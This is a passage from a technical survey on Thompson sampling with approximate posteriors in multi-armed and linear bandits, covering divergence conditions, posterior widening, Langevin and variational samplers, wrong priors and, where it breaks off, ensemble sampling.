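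Frequentist regret is then sublinear, $o(T)$, by their Theorem 3. The result holds for any number of arms and any $\alpha \le 0$, provided that the α-divergence between the posterior's and the sampler's distributions over arm choices stays below a constant $\epsilon$, which may be very large. The theorem covers Gaussian rewards with known variance and independent Gaussian priors. It also covers a wider family of reward distributions with correlated priors, if the parameters lie in a bounded range and the prior density is bounded away from zero there.

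The proof has four steps.

1. **Every arm gets infinitely many pulls.** In round $t$ the agent pulls each arm with probability at least $\eta_t/K$, and these probabilities sum to infinity.
2. **The posterior concentrates.** By a lemma from earlier work on identifying the best arm, the posterior probability of the truly best arm then goes to one. The lemma has a converse: if the probabilities of pulling some arm have a finite sum, the posterior never rules that arm out.
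3. **The approximation follows.** Suppose the sampler kept a probability of at least $v$ on a wrong arm while the posterior probability $u$ of that arm went to zero. At $\alpha = 0$ the divergence contains the term $v\log(v/u)$, which would grow without limit and break the bound. Negative orders behave the same way.
4. **The loss per round vanishes.** The sampler picks wrong arms with a probability that goes to zero, so the average of that probability over rounds goes to zero too. The share of forced pulls also vanishes, because $\eta_t$ does.

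### How slowly the loss can vanish

Theorem 3 gives no rate because the second and third steps only describe limits. A bounded KL divergence also makes the approximation follow the posterior very slowly. With two arms and $\mathrm{KL}(Q_t,\Pi_t)$ at most 0.5, the sampler can still give the wrong arm the following probabilities.

| Posterior probability of the wrong arm | Largest probability under the sampler |
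|---|---|
| 1% | 22% |
| One in a million | 5% |
| One in a trillion | 2% |

Once the posterior probability $u$ is small, the largest value is roughly $\epsilon/\log(1/u)$, so the exploration rate matters a great deal. In the earlier two-armed example, arm 1 is better by 0.1 and the noise has standard deviation 0.2. At an exploration rate of $1/t$, a million rounds contain only about seven forced pulls of arm 1. If those pulls return the true mean, the posterior still gives the wrong ranking a probability of about 12%. A sampler with an error threshold of 2.2 could then have picked arm 2 in every unforced round, with a regret of nearly 100,000. Theorem 3 applies to this agent, but its guarantee has no practical effect within a million rounds.

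At a rate of $1/\sqrt{t}$, there are about a thousand forced pulls of each arm, and those of arm 2 add about 100 to the regret. By the end, any sampler with the same threshold has to pick arm 1 about 98% of the time. A rough calculation suggests that when the gap is fixed, the forced pulls and the sampler's remaining mistakes each add regret on the order of $\sqrt{T}$. A good sampler would also incur the $\sqrt{T}$ regret from forced pulls, even though its regret might have been logarithmic without them.

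### Fifty arms

Phan and colleagues tested forced exploration on a 50-armed bandit with two common approximations, an ensemble of five models and mean-field variational inference, which treats the arms as independent. They filled a 50 × 50 matrix $A$ with random numbers between 0 and 1, used $A^\top A/50$ as the covariance of a Gaussian prior with mean zero, and drew the arms' true mean rewards from that prior. The reward noise had variance one. They ran each approximation 1,000 times, with 3,000 rounds per run.

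The exploration rate was $50/t$, which gives about 254 forced pulls, or five per arm, if rates above one are treated as one. Adding these pulls lowered the regret of both methods. In the two-armed example, a rate of $1/t$ gave about five forced pulls in 100 rounds, which helped a two-member ensemble and the narrowed Gaussian but not the widened one.

Swap tests show that this is because the five-member ensemble and the mean-field method collected poor data, although they chose arms reasonably well from good data. When they chose arms using a posterior that exact sampling had updated, their regret fell significantly. When exact sampling used a posterior that one of these methods had updated, its regret was about as high as that method's own. Phan and colleagues think that the methods' data probably made the posterior concentrate on the wrong arms.

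This is unsurprising for the ensemble, since five models can favor at most five of the 50 arms in any round. For the mean-field method, the cause is its formula, which gives each arm the variance it would have if the agent already knew the means of all the others. With a prior of this kind, the difference between two arms initially has a standard deviation of about 0.4, which the approximation usually reduces to less than 0.1. A few early rewards can then settle the agent's choices. Phan and colleagues describe the method as minimizing $\mathrm{KL}(\Pi_t,Q_t)$, but the formula they used minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(Q_t,\Pi_t)$, the order-zero divergence that Theorem 3 covers.

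They also apply the theorem to ensembles whose size grows like $\log T$, using an earlier bound whose published proof is incorrect, according to Janz and colleagues. Forced exploration cannot help a sampler that explores too much. Ruling out that failure too requires restricting the error itself.

### Bounding two divergences at once

Let an event have probability $u$ under the posterior and $v$ under the approximation. The event might be "arm 2 is better" or "the mean of arm 1 exceeds 0.6". Grouping models never increases an α-divergence, so for any order outside the interval from 0 to 1, a divergence of at most $\epsilon$ implies

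$$u^{\alpha}\,v^{1-\alpha} \le 1+\epsilon\,\alpha(\alpha-1).$$

For $\alpha > 1$ this is a lower limit on $v$, and for $\alpha < 0$ it is an upper limit. With orders 2 and −1 the two limits are

$$\frac{u^2}{1+2\epsilon} \;\le\; v \;\le\; \sqrt{(1+2\epsilon)\,u}.$$

Both limits are needed. The lower limit excludes a sampler that never picks the best arm, since $v$ cannot be zero when $u$ is positive. The upper limit excludes a sampler that keeps a fixed probability on the wrong arm, since $v$ must go to zero as $u$ does. As $u$ shrinks, the upper limit falls much faster than the KL bound in the table above. With $\epsilon = 0.5$ and a posterior probability of one in a million for the wrong arm, the sampler can pick that arm with probability at most 0.14%, compared with 5% under the KL bound.

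In their 2024 paper on linear bandits, Huang and colleagues assume that $D_{\alpha_1}(\Pi_t,Q_t) \le \epsilon$ and $D_{\alpha_2}(\Pi_t,Q_t) \le \epsilon$ in every round, for some $\alpha_1 > 1$ and $\alpha_2 < 0$. The constant $\epsilon$ can be any finite number. They also assume action vectors of length at most one, a known bound on the length of $\theta^*$ and light-tailed noise. The set of actions may be infinite and may change between rounds. With high probability, linear Thompson sampling then has regret of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt{T}$ up to logarithms, which is the benchmark rate without approximation.

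Their proof relies on two properties of the sampling distribution. The distribution must put enough probability on models that overestimate the reward of any given action, and it must rarely produce models far from the estimate. The bound at $\alpha_1$ preserves the first property and the bound at $\alpha_2$ preserves the second, both with worse constants.

These constants can be large. A Gaussian draw lands at least one standard deviation above its mean with probability 0.159. At order 2 and $\epsilon = 0.5$, a draw from the approximation is only guaranteed to land there with probability $0.159^2/2 \approx 0.013$. The regret bound is roughly inversely proportional to this probability, so it becomes about twelve times larger, and the other divergence adds a smaller increase. This is only an upper bound, so an approximate sampler may still match or beat the exact one on a particular problem.

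### Bayesian upper confidence bounds

The same approach works for a rule that does not sample. A Bayesian upper confidence bound agent computes a high quantile of the posterior for each action's mean reward and takes the action with the highest one. With the 90% quantile, for example, the agent scores each action by a value that its true mean has a 10% posterior chance of exceeding. Actions with uncertain mean rewards get high quantiles, so the agent explores them.

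For linear bandits, using quantiles instead of Thompson samples reduces the regret bound by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$. An action's quantile depends only on the uncertainty in that action's direction, while a Thompson sample is a random vector about $\sqrt{d}$ times longer than its spread in any one direction. Huang and colleagues prove regret of order $d\sqrt{T}$ up to logarithms, which is the best possible rate, and show that it also holds with approximate posteriors under the two-divergence condition. They also assume that the tails of the distribution in any single direction do not depend on $d$, which is true of Gaussians.

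The saving requires more computation. With a Gaussian posterior, an action's quantile is its estimated reward plus a multiple of $\|x\|_{V_t^{-1}}$, as in ordinary upper confidence bound algorithms. Maximizing that sum over a large action set can be much harder than finding the best action under one sampled model.

Bounding a single divergence is not enough for this rule either. In a two-armed example, Huang and colleagues leave the better arm's distribution unchanged and move some of the worse arm's probability above the better arm's quantile. The agent then pulls the worse arm in every round. At $\alpha = 1$, this requires an error greater than the negative logarithm of the quantile level, which is about 0.51 for the 60% quantile and 0.11 for the 90% quantile.

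An earlier result for K-armed bandits is less secure. *Generalized Bayesian Upper Confidence Bound with Approximate Inference for Bandit Problems* (Huang, Lam and colleagues, 2022) claims regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithms, when rewards are 0 or 1 and both directions of the KL divergence stay below $\epsilon$ for each arm. The original Bayesian UCB rule uses a quantile that leaves out a tail of about $1/t$ in round $t$. The paper enlarges this tail to about $1/\sqrt{t}$ because inference errors shift the more extreme quantile too much.

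Their analysis relies on a theorem about how far a KL error can shift a quantile, and part of that theorem does not hold as stated. It implies that, for an error of 0.5, the approximation gives at most about 2.2% probability to any tail with a posterior probability of 1%. The first row of the table above is a counterexample, with a probability of 22% and a KL divergence of only about 0.2 in the other direction. The claimed rate may still be correct, but it needs another proof. Huang and colleagues report that the version of the paper published in 2023 reaches the optimal rate with two bounded α-divergences. They restate its quantile theorem for orders above 1 and below 0, where the inequality given earlier supports it.

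### Can a practitioner check the condition?

When both distributions are Gaussian with the same mean, the divergence of order 2 is infinite if the approximation has less than half the correct variance in any direction, and the divergence of order −1 is infinite if it has more than twice the correct variance. Since $\alpha_1$ may be any number above 1 and $\alpha_2$ any number below 0, choosing orders closer to 1 and 0 keeps the divergences finite for larger mismatches, but the regret bound quickly gets looser. If the variance is only 9% of the correct one, as for the narrowed Gaussian of the previous section, $\alpha_1$ must be below 1.1, and a factor in the regret bound rises from about six without approximation to more than 100 million.

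An error in the mean is harder to tolerate because it has to shrink as fast as the posterior narrows. Suppose an approximation always overestimates one arm by 0.01, with noise of standard deviation 0.2. The KL divergence grows from about 0.13 after 100 pulls to 12.5 after 10,000, and continues to grow. If the gap between the arms is 0.1, this bias does no lasting harm, since the agent still ranks the arms correctly. The bounded-error condition, though sufficient for low regret, is therefore not necessary.

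For a neural network, we can't compute the exact posterior, so we can't compare the approximation with it. Variational inference gives $\mathrm{KL}(Q_t,\Pi_t)$ only up to an unknown constant, and that divergence is of order 0, which is outside the range the theorem needs. Estimating $D_{\alpha_1}$ from the approximation's own samples is unreliable, because the regions that the approximation misses can make the divergence large but contribute few or no samples.

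Guarantees for finite ensembles need a different argument because an ensemble fails the theorem's condition. The theorem requires a density that is positive wherever the posterior's is, but an ensemble puts all its probability on $m$ points. Grouping models by their best arm does not help if some arm has positive posterior probability of being best but is not the best arm under any ensemble member, because the divergence is then infinite at any order above 1.

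In their linear-bandit experiments, Huang and colleagues replace the inverse of $V_t$ with the inverse of its diagonal. With ten arms, up to 20 features and up to 1,000 rounds, regret over ten runs stayed similar to that of the exact methods. With 500 to 2,000 features, approximate Thompson sampling ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as the exact version. But the action vectors pointed in random directions in every round, which keeps the off-diagonal entries of $V_t$ fairly small, so strongly correlated features would be a harder test.

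More basically, it is hard to read the theorem as showing that accurate inference helps, because what the paper calls the exact posterior is not the Bayesian posterior. It is centered on the ridge estimate but is wider than the Bayesian posterior by a factor of order $\sqrt{d\log T}$. An agent that sampled perfectly from the Bayesian posterior would have less than half the required variance, so its divergence at order 2 would be infinite.

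### Why frequentist proofs widen the posterior

The widening comes from an argument about optimism. A draw is optimistic if the best reward it predicts is at least the true best reward. Hamidi and Bayati state the argument as a theorem. Let $\beta$ be a bound on the distance between $\hat\theta_t$ and $\theta^*$, in the norm that $V_t$ defines, and let the agent multiply the posterior's standard deviations by $c$. If each draw is optimistic with probability at least $\kappa$ whenever this bound holds, regret is at most of order

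$$\beta\, c\,\sqrt{dT/\kappa}$$

up to logarithms. With $d$ unknown parameters, $\beta$ has to be about $\sqrt{d}$, again ignoring logarithms.

In the worst case, the estimation error lies entirely in the direction of the best action $x^*$. The agent underestimates that action's reward by $\beta\|x^*\|_{V_t^{-1}}$, while its draws of the reward have a standard deviation of only $c\|x^*\|_{V_t^{-1}}$. A draw must therefore land $\beta/c$ standard deviations above its mean to be optimistic about $x^*$. Without widening, this threshold is about 4.5 standard deviations in 20 dimensions, which a draw exceeds about four times in a million, and ten standard deviations in 100 dimensions, which never happens in practice.

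When $c = \sqrt{d}$, the draw needs to be only one standard deviation above its mean, which happens 16% of the time in any dimension. Setting both $\beta$ and $c$ to $\sqrt{d}$ in the bound gives the familiar $d^{3/2}\sqrt{T}$.

The Bayesian argument doesn't require widening the posterior, because under a correct prior and noise model, the true parameter has the same distribution as the posterior sample, given the data. The estimation error doesn't tend to align with the best action unless someone who knows the true parameter chooses which actions are available.

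### What can happen without widening

Hamidi and Bayati begin with an adversary who knows $\theta^*$ and picks the available actions in response to the agent's estimates. The prior variance of each parameter and the noise variance are both one. In each of the first $d$ rounds the agent has only one action, which reveals one parameter with noise. Afterwards the estimate $\hat\theta$ and the error $E = \theta^*-\hat\theta$ are independent, each with variance ½ per parameter. The adversary then offers two actions in every round, the zero vector and

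$$A = \frac{-\hat\theta+2E}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

With $d = 100$, the true reward of $A$ is about 5, but the agent estimates it at about −5, and its draws have a standard deviation of only 1.1. It therefore picks $A$ about once in 260,000 rounds. In every other round it picks the zero vector, loses about 5 units of reward and learns nothing, because the zero vector's reward does not depend on $\theta^*$. If the standard deviation were ten times larger, the agent would pick $A$ about a third of the time and soon discover its mistake.

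Their rigorous examples require only a mismatch between the agent's assumptions and the truth, not such an adversary. Even data with less noise than the agent expects can cause the failure. Suppose the agent assumes noise of variance one, but the rewards contain no noise. It observes two parameters once each and, because it expects noise, shrinks both estimates halfway toward zero. It then observes one of the two again, usually the one that looks larger, and this moves that estimate closer to the truth. The estimate for the smaller parameter stays too close to zero, which is too high when that parameter is negative, as it often is. On average, the sum of the two estimates is then too high by about 0.054.

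This bias is tiny, but it has the same sign in every pair of parameters. After many such pairs, the environment offers the zero vector and an action $A$ that points against all the biases at once. The agent underestimates $A$ by an amount that grows like the square root of the number of pairs, while the spread of its draws for $A$ stays constant. Hamidi and Bayati prove that with constant probability $A$ is the better action, and that the agent can keep rejecting it for a number of rounds exponential in $d$.

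By their formula, this takes many parameters. With 100 pairs, the accumulated bias is only about half a unit, and the agent would soon try $A$. With 10,000 pairs, the bias is about 5.4 units, and the agent would typically try $A$ in fewer than one round in 100,000. The example therefore matters more for very large models than for a bandit with 20 features. Hamidi and Bayati also describe a deliberate version, in which a firm that knows more about the parameters than its competitor sends agents to the competitor's platform to control which options the platform's algorithm is given.

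### When widening is unnecessary

Widening by $\sqrt{d}$ protects against an error in the direction of the best action. If the best action changes direction from round to round, no single error can stay aligned with it. Hamidi and Bayati show that a slightly modified algorithm then needs a widening factor that does not grow with $d$, apart from logarithmic factors, under conditions on how diverse the best actions are.

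Abeille and colleagues show that the shape of the action set can also remove the need for optimistic draws, provided the set is smooth and strongly convex. On a ball, the best action for a sampled parameter vector points in the direction of that vector. If the draw is 0.1 radians off the true direction, the agent loses about 0.5% of the best possible reward, and its action has a sideways component of 0.1. The action's information about the sideways direction is the square of that component. The loss and the information are both proportional to the square of the angle, so the agent gains information in proportion to the reward it loses, whether or not the draw was optimistic. The proof does not cover finite lists of actions, though exact sampling may still work on some of them.

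### What to aim for instead of closeness

In a linear bandit, a designer who wants a frequentist guarantee should therefore not simply make $Q_t$ as close as possible to the posterior. Janz and colleagues match the noise in their ensembles to the size of a confidence region for $\theta^*$ instead of to the posterior. They want a constant fraction of the models to be optimistic in every round, and their regret bound depends on this fraction.

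For Bayesian regret under a correct prior, it remains sensible to approximate the posterior closely, since the guarantee for the widened version is worse by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$, or ten in 100 dimensions. Widening the posterior protects against a wrong model, and whether that protection justifies the weaker guarantee depends on how far the designer can trust the prior and the noise model.

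## Errors that shrink as data arrive

With more computation, an agent can reduce the error in its approximate posterior as data arrive. Its regret then depends on how fast the error shrinks.

### How fast the error has to shrink

For Bayesian regret with K arms, the answer follows from Russo and Van Roy's proof. Suppose that the rewards and the upper confidence bounds $U_t(a)$ all lie between 0 and 1. Let $\delta_t$ be the total variation distance between the agent's probabilities of picking each arm and the posterior probabilities that each arm is best. The expectations of $U_t(A_t)$ and $U_t(A^*)$ then differ by at most $\mathbb{E}[\delta_t]$. The rest of the proof does not change, so for some constant $C$,

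$$BR(T) \le C\sqrt{KT\log T} + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}[\delta_t].$$

This bound already allows for the poor data that a bad sampler may collect, because $\Pi_t$ is the posterior given the agent's own data.

To keep regret at order $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithms, the errors must sum to order $\sqrt{T}$. An error of $t^{-1/2}$ is small enough:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} t^{-1/2} \le \int_0^T t^{-1/2}\,dt = 2\sqrt{T}.$$

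| Error in round $t$ | Sum over 10,000 rounds | Sum over 1,000,000 rounds | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 10,000 | $T$ |
| $t^{-1/4}$ | 1,333 | 42,163 | $T^{3/4}$ |
| $t^{-1/2}$ | 199 | 1,999 | $\sqrt{T}$ |
| $1/t$ | 10 | 14 | $\log T$ |

With ten arms, $\sqrt{KT}$ is about 316 after 10,000 rounds and 3,162 after a million. An error of $t^{-1/2}$ in round $t$ adds regret equal to about 63% of $\sqrt{KT}$ at both horizons. A constant error of 0.01 adds half as much regret as this shrinking error over 10,000 rounds, but five times as much over a million. Total variation distance is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, so it shrinks at least as fast as $t^{-1/2}$ if the KL divergence in either direction shrinks like $1/t$.

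A shrinking error also limits how long the agent can neglect an arm. If an arm has a 1% posterior probability of being best and the agent never picks it, the error is at least 0.01. If the error can be at most $t^{-1/2}$ in round $t$, the agent can neglect the arm this way for at most 10,000 rounds.

### Errors that depend on pulls

In practice, how accurate an approximation is usually depends on how much data the agent has about each arm, not on the number of rounds. In *On Thompson Sampling with Langevin Algorithms*, Mazumdar, Pacchiano and colleagues (2020) give an example with two Gaussian arms whose means are 1 and 0. For the better arm, the agent samples from the exact posterior. After $n$ pulls of the worse arm, it draws the value 2 for that arm with probability $n^{-a}$ and otherwise samples from the exact posterior. The total variation error is at most $n^{-a}$, and they conclude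 that regret over $T$ rounds is at least of order $T^{1-a}$.

In this example regret grows faster, because $n$ increases only when the agent pulls the worse arm. It does so with probability about $n^{-a}$ per round, so after $T$ rounds $n$ is roughly $((1+a)T)^{1/(1+a)}$. With $a = 1/2$, the agent pulls the worse arm about 13,100 times in a million rounds, compared with about 2,000 if $n$ increased every round. With $a = 1$, the counts are about 1,400 and 14. An error of $1/n$ is therefore too large for logarithmic regret here, although Mazumdar and colleagues' lower bound does not rule it out.

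The approximation in the example is harmful because its rare wrong draws are far from the truth. An approximation that moves every draw slightly can have a larger total variation error and still rank the arms correctly. Mazumdar and colleagues therefore measure error by Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other.

### Langevin sampling step by step

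Langevin sampling is a Markov chain Monte Carlo method that adds noise to gradient descent. For an arm with rewards $X_1,\dots,X_n$ and prior density $\pi$, let

$$U_n(\theta) = -\log\pi(\theta) - \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(X_i\mid\theta).$$

The posterior density is proportional to $e^{-U_n(\theta)}$. The sampler repeats the update

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - h\,\nabla U_n(\theta) + \sqrt{2h}\,\xi,$$

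where $h$ is the step size and $\xi$ is fresh standard Gaussian noise. The gradient pulls $\theta$ toward the posterior's peak and the noise spreads it out. The agent never needs the normalizing integral, because a constant factor in the density does not affect the gradient.

Mazumdar and colleagues' agent samples each arm's parameters as follows.

1. It starts from the arm's sample in the previous round (a warm start).
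2. It computes the gradient from all the arm's past rewards, or estimates it from a random batch of them.
3. It takes a step and adds noise, and repeats this a fixed number of times.
4. It adds further Gaussian noise, with variance proportional to $1/n$, to the result.

It then pulls the arm with the highest predicted mean.

Suppose the agent in the earlier two-armed example has pulled arm 1 a hundred times. The posterior has precision 2,504 and standard deviation 0.02. With $h = 0.2/2504$, each step removes 20% of the distance to the posterior mean. The samples' long-run variance is about 11% too large because the steps are discrete. Halving $h$ would roughly halve this excess but double the number of steps needed.

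The step size $h$ must shrink as data arrive. If the agent kept the same $h$, after slightly more than 1,000 pulls each step would overshoot the posterior mean and end farther from it than it began, and the chain would diverge. With $h$ proportional to $1/n$, each step removes a fixed share of the distance to the mean.

Warm starts, which begin each chain at the previous sample, keep the number of steps constant as data arrive. After a hundred pulls, one more reward typically moves the posterior mean by 0.002, a tenth of the posterior's standard deviation, so the previous sample's distribution is already close to the new posterior. A chain started at the prior mean, 0.5 away, would need about 25 steps to come within a tenth of a standard deviation. After 10,000 pulls it would need about 35, because the posterior would be narrower.

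### The guarantee for K arms

Mazumdar and colleagues prove regret of order $\log T$ for fixed gaps, the same order as for exact sampling. The number of steps and the batch size are both of order $\kappa^2$, where the condition number $\kappa$ compares the largest and smallest curvature of the log-likelihood. Neither grows with $T$.

The proof requires the likelihood to be strongly log-concave, meaning that for every possible reward, the log-likelihood curves downward in all parameter directions by at least a fixed amount. The log-likelihood must also be smooth, which limits how fast its gradient can change. The true reward distribution must be strongly log-concave too, the prior must be log-concave and smooth, and each arm's mean reward must be linear in its parameters.

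The sampling error shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, the same rate at which the posterior narrows, so the guaranteed accuracy does not improve relative to the posterior's width. For one parameter, $\kappa = 1$ and a prior centered on the truth, the bound allows an average displacement of about 18 posterior standard deviations, though the error in the worked example is far smaller. Such an error is compatible with logarithmic regret for the same reason that the constant error of a uniformly widened Gaussian is. The extra noise in step 4 makes draws for the best arm optimistic often enough to protect against under-exploration.

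In simulations with Gaussian rewards and 100 runs per setting, Langevin and exact sampling had nearly the same regret, whether the prior ranked the arms correctly, ranked them in reverse or did not distinguish between them. When the ranking was reversed, an upper confidence bound algorithm had lower regret than both.

### Linear bandits and the cost of poor conditioning

Requiring each reward's likelihood to be strongly log-concave is a severe restriction. In a linear bandit, one reward carries no information about directions orthogonal to the chosen action, so its log-likelihood is flat in those directions. *Langevin Monte Carlo for Contextual Bandits* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) avoids this assumption by running the chain on the ridge regression loss, whose curvature comes from the whole design matrix $V_t$. The analysis assumes only light-tailed noise around a linear mean. The algorithm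 samples from a widened distribution, as linear Thompson sampling with variance inflation does, and with high probability it has the same order of regret, $d^{3/2}\sqrt{T}$ up to logarithms.

The number of steps per round is

$$\kappa_t\,\log\left(3R\sqrt{2dT\log(T^3/\delta)}\right),$$

where $R$ measures the noise, $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure, and $\kappa_t$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of $V_t$. With 20 dimensions, 10,000 rounds, $R=1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this is about nine steps when $\kappa_t = 1$ and 93 when $\kappa_t = 10$.

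In the worst case $\kappa_t$ grows in proportion to $t$, and a successful agent can cause this growth. If the set of actions is fixed and the agent settles on the best one, the eigenvalue in that action's direction keeps growing while the others hardly change. The steepest direction limits the step size, so the flattest direction needs many small steps. The number of steps the theory requires stays bounded, up to a logarithm, only if the chosen actions remain diverse. In their simulated linear bandits, Xu and colleagues used 100 steps per round and got lower regret than with exact linear Thompson sampling, after tuning both methods.

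### One step per reward

*Rethinking Langevin Thompson Sampling from A Stochastic Approximation Perspective* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation to one gradient step per new reward for K-armed bandits. The agent computes the gradient from only the newest reward, takes a noisy Langevin step, and moves its estimate a fraction of the way to the result. The fraction shrinks like $1/n$, so old rewards keep their influence and the agent does not have to store them.

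This chain's noise shrinks faster than the posterior narrows, so the chain does not track the posterior. Its estimate converges to the true parameter much as a sample average does. The agent explores by adding Gaussian noise with variance $1/(\tau n)$ when it chooses an arm. Wang and colleagues prove regret of order $\sqrt{KT}$ up to logarithmic factors, and logarithmic regret when the gaps are fixed. They still assume strong log-concavity for every reward.

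The theorem requires the constant $\tau$ to be small. For Gaussian rewards with variance one, its conditions imply draws with at least 256 times the variance of an exact posterior under a flat prior. Wang and colleagues' tests of individual design choices used $\tau = 1$, which gives draws with about the same variance as the posterior. In the experiments, the agent also pulled each arm several times at the start and averaged the gradients of several recent rewards. With too few initial pulls or too few recent rewards, regret could grow almost linearly. These experiments therefore support a modified algorithm with settings the theorem does not cover.

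### Variational Thompson sampling

Instead of a single sample, Clavier, Huix and Durmus (2023), in *VITS*, carry a whole Gaussian distribution from round to round. Each update draws a parameter vector from the current Gaussian, moves the mean down the gradient of $U_t$ (the negative log posterior of the whole model) at that draw, and adjusts the covariance using the curvature. With one parameter, curvature $P$ and standard deviation $b$, the covariance update is

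$$b \leftarrow (1-hP)\,b + \frac{h}{b}.$$

The two terms balance when $b^2 = 1/P$, which is the posterior variance if the posterior is Gaussian.

For linear bandits with a Gaussian prior, Clavier and colleagues prove a high-probability regret bound of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors. Each round takes on the order of $\kappa_t^2\log(dT\log T)$ steps. In the example above, their full formula gives about 190 steps when $\kappa_t = 1$ and about 13,700 when $\kappa_t = 10$.

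The method avoids linear regret because it optimizes over Gaussian distributions. The target in the proof is the posterior for a Gaussian noise model with an enlarged variance. This posterior is also Gaussian, so the smallest possible KL divergence is zero. The only errors come from stopping the optimization early and from its random draws, and more steps make these errors as small as the proof requires. The samplers that Phan and colleagues constructed cut or reweight the posterior along the boundary between two rankings, so they are not Gaussian, and an optimizer that converges within the Gaussian family cannot produce them.

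A family that does not contain the posterior offers no such protection. Clavier and colleagues also tried an older variational method that uses mixtures of Gaussians with independent parameters. On a linear bandit with poorly conditioned data, its regret was high and grew linearly. Their own method, with ten steps per round, performed about as well there as exact linear Thompson sampling, while Langevin sampling did worse even with 50 steps. In theory Langevin sampling needs fewer steps, so the theoretical step counts are a poor guide to which method needs less computation in practice.

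| Method | Setting of the proof | Gradient steps per round | Regret, up to logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazumdar and colleagues | K arms, strongly log-concave | Order $\kappa^2$, constant over time | Constant for fixed gaps |
| Xu and colleagues | Linear | Order $\kappa_t$ times a logarithm | $d^{3/2}\sqrt{T}$ |
| Wang and colleagues | K arms, strongly log-concave | 1 | $\sqrt{KT}$ |
| Clavier and colleagues | Linear | Order $\kappa_t^2$ times a logarithm | $d^{3/2}\sqrt{T}$ |

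### A wrong prior followed by exact updating

An agent can also start from the wrong prior and then apply Bayes' rule exactly. The prior is then its only mistake, and data can correct it as long as the prior puts some weight on the truth.

*On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* (Liu and Li, 2015) studies a problem with two actions and two candidate models, where the prior assigns probability $p$ to the true model. Worst-case frequentist regret over $T$ rounds is of order $\sqrt{T/p}$ when $p$ is small and $\sqrt{(1-p)T}$ when $p$ is close to one. For $T$ = 1,000,000, these expressions equal 10,000 at $p = 1\%$ and 100 at $p = 99\%$.

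In the difficult case for small $p$, one action has a known mean of ½, and the other has mean $½+\Delta$ under the true model and $½-\Delta$ under the false one. Only the uncertain action is informative, and the agent initially picks it with probability $p$. Learning which model is true takes about $1/\Delta^2$ pulls of that action, or $1/(p\Delta^2)$ rounds. Nearly every one of those rounds adds $\Delta$ to the regret, so the total is about $1/(p\Delta)$, which does not grow with $T$ for a fixed gap $\Delta$. Regret is largest when $\Delta$ is about $1/\sqrt{pT}$. The agent then learns which model is true only near the end, and the regret is about $\sqrt{T/p}$.

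Exact updating also makes it unlikely that the true model's posterior probability will fall far below its prior value. Liu and Li show that the expected value of one over this probability stays constant under the true model, so the probability has at most a 10% chance of ever falling below a tenth of its prior value.

If there are uncountably many unrelated models, no prior can give each one positive probability, and Liu and Li note that worst-case regret is then linear. K-armed and linear bandits avoid this problem because models with similar parameters predict similar rewards, so a prior only needs to put probability near the true parameters.

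For short tasks, Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, bound the reward lost relative to Thompson sampling with the correct prior. If the two priors differ by $\epsilon$ in total variation and the mean rewards in any environment span at most $B$, the expected difference in total reward is at most

$$2T^2B\epsilon.$$

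One factor of $T$ arises because the two agents might first choose differently in any of the $T$ rounds. In each round, the expected distance between their posteriors is at most $2\epsilon$. The other factor arises because a different choice changes the data and can affect every later round. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $B = 1$, the bound is 2 for a task of ten rounds. At 50 rounds it is uninformative because it equals 50, the largest possible loss. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the quadratic growth is unavoidable in the worst case, up to constants.

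Over longer horizons, the summed-error bound is more useful when there are few arms. Since the expected error is at most $2\epsilon$ per round, Bayesian regret is at most $C\sqrt{KT\log T} + 2\epsilon T$. Regret can actually grow linearly, because the assumed prior may exclude a set of environments with true probability $\epsilon$, in which the agent might never find the best arm. If the assumed prior gives every environment at least some fixed fraction of its true density, regret is sublinear by Russo and Van Roy's density-ratio bound.

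### Which assumptions fail for neural networks

The posterior of a neural network is generally not log-concave. Swapping two hidden units, along with their weights, leaves every prediction unchanged, so a peak in the posterior usually has identical copies elsewhere, with regions of lower density between them. A warm-started Langevin chain with small steps can stay near one peak for the whole run. Missing the identical copies does no harm, but other peaks may correspond to networks that favor different actions. If the chain misses those peaks, the error persists and the agent may under-explore.

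The variational argument also fails, because the posterior is not Gaussian. Clavier and colleagues appeal to the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, under which posteriors approach a Gaussian as data accumulate. The theorem requires data that identify every parameter, but many settings of a network's weights give the same predictions, and a bandit agent collects little data about actions it has abandoned. The method also scales poorly to large networks, since a full covariance matrix for a million weights has $10^{12}$ entries. Clavier and colleagues acknowledge that their proof covers only the linear setting, although the method is mainly of interest for nonlinear problems.

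The results on wrong priors assume that the true environment is among the candidates, but the network may be unable to reproduce the true reward function with any setting of its weights. In that case, Bayes' rule cannot remove the error, however much data the agent collects.

Xu and colleagues ran experiments with neural networks but have no regret proof for them. On four standard classification datasets, their agent had lower regret than the other neural methods they tested. On the CIFAR-10 image dataset, it took 9 seconds to choose actions for 1,000 rounds, compared with 174 seconds for a neural Thompson sampler that uses a Gaussian approximation. Its regret on CIFAR-10 also appeared sublinear, but the dataset they used had only 10,000 images. By the summed-error bound, a constant error of 0.01 would add at most 100 to Bayesian regret over 10,000 rounds, so the regret curve is weak evidence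 that the sampling error shrinks.

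## Ensemble sampling: the algorithm and its first guarantees

An ensemble agent generates its approximate posterior samples during training, rather than in every round as Langevin and variational agents do. The quality of the approximation depends mainly on the number of ensemble members, $m$.

*Ensemble Sampling* (Lu and Van Roy, 2017) turned this idea into a general algorithm, starting from an earlier deep reinforcement learning method that had no supporting theory. Lu and Van Roy wanted an algorithm that works with neural networks and whose computation per round does not grow as data accumulate.

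### The algorithm

Before the first round, the agent draws $m$ starting points $\tilde\theta_0^1,\dots,\tilde\theta_0^m$ independently from the prior. In each round $t$, it does the following.

1. It picks one of the $m$ members uniformly at random.
2. It takes the action $X_t$ that has the highest mean reward under that member's parameters.
3. It observes the reward $Y_t$.
4. For every member $j$, it draws Gaussian noise $W_t^j$ with the same variance $\sigma^2$ as the noise in the rewards, and gives that member the perturbed reward $Y_t + W_t^j$.
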